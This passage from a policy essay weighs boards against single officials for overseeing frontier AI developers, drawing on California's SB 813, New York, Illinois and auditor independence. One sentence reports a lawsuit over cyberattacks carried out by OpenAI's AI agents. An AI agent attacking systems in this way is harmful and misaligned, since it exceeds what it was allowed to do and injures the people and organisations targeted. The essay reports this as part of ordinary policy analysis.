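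The board had serious weaknesses, though. Microsoft cooperated voluntarily, and another company might have refused. The department asked Congress for the power to demand documents, but Congress never granted it. Government officials also strongly influenced which incidents the board examined. Biden's order had told the board to start with the 2020 SolarWinds attack, in which Russian hackers got into many federal agencies, but the board never investigated it. ProPublica reported in 2024 that this had spared Microsoft earlier scrutiny, because the hackers had also exploited a weakness in a Microsoft product.

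The board scored worst on stability. Congress had not written it into law, so a new administration could end its work immediately. In January 2025, the department dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, which stopped the board's investigation into how Chinese hackers had broken into American telephone companies.

### Regulating AI without a board

California now relies on the Government Operations Agency, whose secretary answers to the governor. The Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), signed on September 18, moved the agency's deadline for setting SB 813's criteria for independent verification organizations from January 2028 to May 1, 2027. It also set a December 2027 deadline for part of the agency's work on a separate registry of AI auditors. A governor who shared control of the agency with a board could not have shortened the timetable so easily.

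The order also asked for recommendations on stronger laws, and Newsom released them on November 18, two months later. Four outside experts had advised the agency: two professors of AI governance, a former White House science adviser, and a former Google and Twitter product leader. None represented a frontier developer or the open-source community. The recommendations include mandatory safety standards and independent testing, as well as powers to order the immediate shutdown of a model and to limit the use of AI to design its successors, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

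The privacy agency spent years on its hardest rules, but comparing the two agencies' speed is too favorable to the Government Operations Agency, because its recommendations won't be binding unless the legislature turns them into law. A new governor could also withdraw the executive order, which would restore SB 813's later deadline.

The proposed powers go far beyond those in SB 1047, where the agency's main powers were to adjust a threshold and write rules for auditors. This strengthens the case for a check on the regulator. But a board would be badly suited to ordering an emergency shutdown, because California's open-meeting law normally requires ten days' notice of a meeting. One official could order the shutdown, and the board could decide within a week or two whether it should continue, as with an emergency cut in the threshold.

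SB 813 leaves much of the checking to private auditors. The statute, as reproduced by CalMatters, lets them accept payment from the companies they assess as long as the amount doesn't depend on the result. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that a staff member at the testing organization METR told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. It also reports a recommendation that the state consider assigning auditors to companies. That would remove much of the pressure but give considerable power to whoever made the assignments. The law also directs the agency to consult start-ups, academics, unions and consumer groups as appropriate, but it doesn't name open-source developers.

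California can also enforce the law without a board. In the same week as the recommendations, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over cyberattacks its agents had carried out. An elected attorney general doesn't need the governor's permission to sue, so the state already has some of the independence a board might provide.

New York put the office that will oversee frontier developers in its Department of Financial Services, which wrote the cybersecurity rules quickly. A single superintendent, whom the governor appoints with the state senate's consent, runs the department. The office should benefit from the department's experienced examiners and legal staff, but it will have no board to protect it from a governor who wants lenient supervision.

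Illinois relies more heavily on auditors. Each audit report must describe any important departures from the law, assess the developer's internal controls and disclose the auditors' conflicts of interest, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. Developers must publish a summary. But the developer chooses the auditor. The auditor must also follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", and few such standards exist in this field. A board or agency could help by writing them.

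Staff at the Commerce Department's AI standards center, which is supposed to be independent, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). A board might not have prevented this, since the president can now dismiss most federal commissioners at will. At a state agency, board members appointed by several different officials could at least ask about such an arrangement in public.

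### Rulemaking procedure and the case for a central body

The California Chamber of Commerce also feared that SB 813's proposed commission would bypass the state's Administrative Procedure Act when it adopted standards. The act requires agencies to publish a proposed regulation, accept comments and give reasons, and it lets people challenge the result in court. The bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the act. Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection suggested that it should apply when the commission adopted its final standards.

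The Chamber was right that a body with influence over companies should have to explain itself. But the procedure is slow, as the privacy agency's experience shows, and it gives well-funded opponents many chances to object. Removing the commission didn't settle whether the act applies, because the final law requires the Government Operations Agency to publish its criteria but doesn't mention the act. California generally treats any rule that an agency applies to everyone in a class as a regulation, so the agency may well have to follow the full procedure before May 2027.

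The software trade group BSA wrote that the August amendments "appropriately remove" the commission, even though two of the seats were reserved for business, along with the state's power to write safety standards. BSA would have had more reason to keep the commission if it had expected to control it. This is weak evidence against the fear that industry would capture the commission, because BSA may have wanted no state standards at all.

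In a 2024 report, the Little Hoover Commission argued for a central council, warning of bias, misinformation and failures of oversight if departments adopted AI without clear safeguards or coordination. This is a good argument for putting one body in charge, so that departments don't repeat or contradict one another. It is a weaker argument for a board, since a single official with enough authority could also coordinate departments, and probably faster. The argument also concerns the state's own purchases and programs, not the supervision of frontier developers.

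A proposed ballot measure went further than either SB 813 or the Little Hoover Commission. It would have created a California AI Safety Commission, a new agency with seven appointed members, according to the Attorney General of California's *Regulates Certain Large Artificial Intelligence (AI) Companies* (2026). Developers would have had to give it safety plans and notify it before expanding their systems' capabilities. The commission itself would have been the regulator, which made the proposal much closer to the privacy agency's model than to SB 1047's. Like the privacy agency in its early days, it would have had to hire experts and write rules at the same time, but in a field that changes much faster.

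Any of these arrangements can fail for lack of resources. Many states have appointed officials to lead their work on AI, but a survey by the National Association of State Chief Information Officers found that many of those officials lack staff, money and authority, according to StateScoop's *As states move quickly to govern AI, dedicated oversight remains a challenge* (2026). SB 1047 had the same weakness after Wiener abolished the Frontier Model Division. If a legislature can afford only a few AI experts, they will probably do more good on the regulator's staff than on a board above it.
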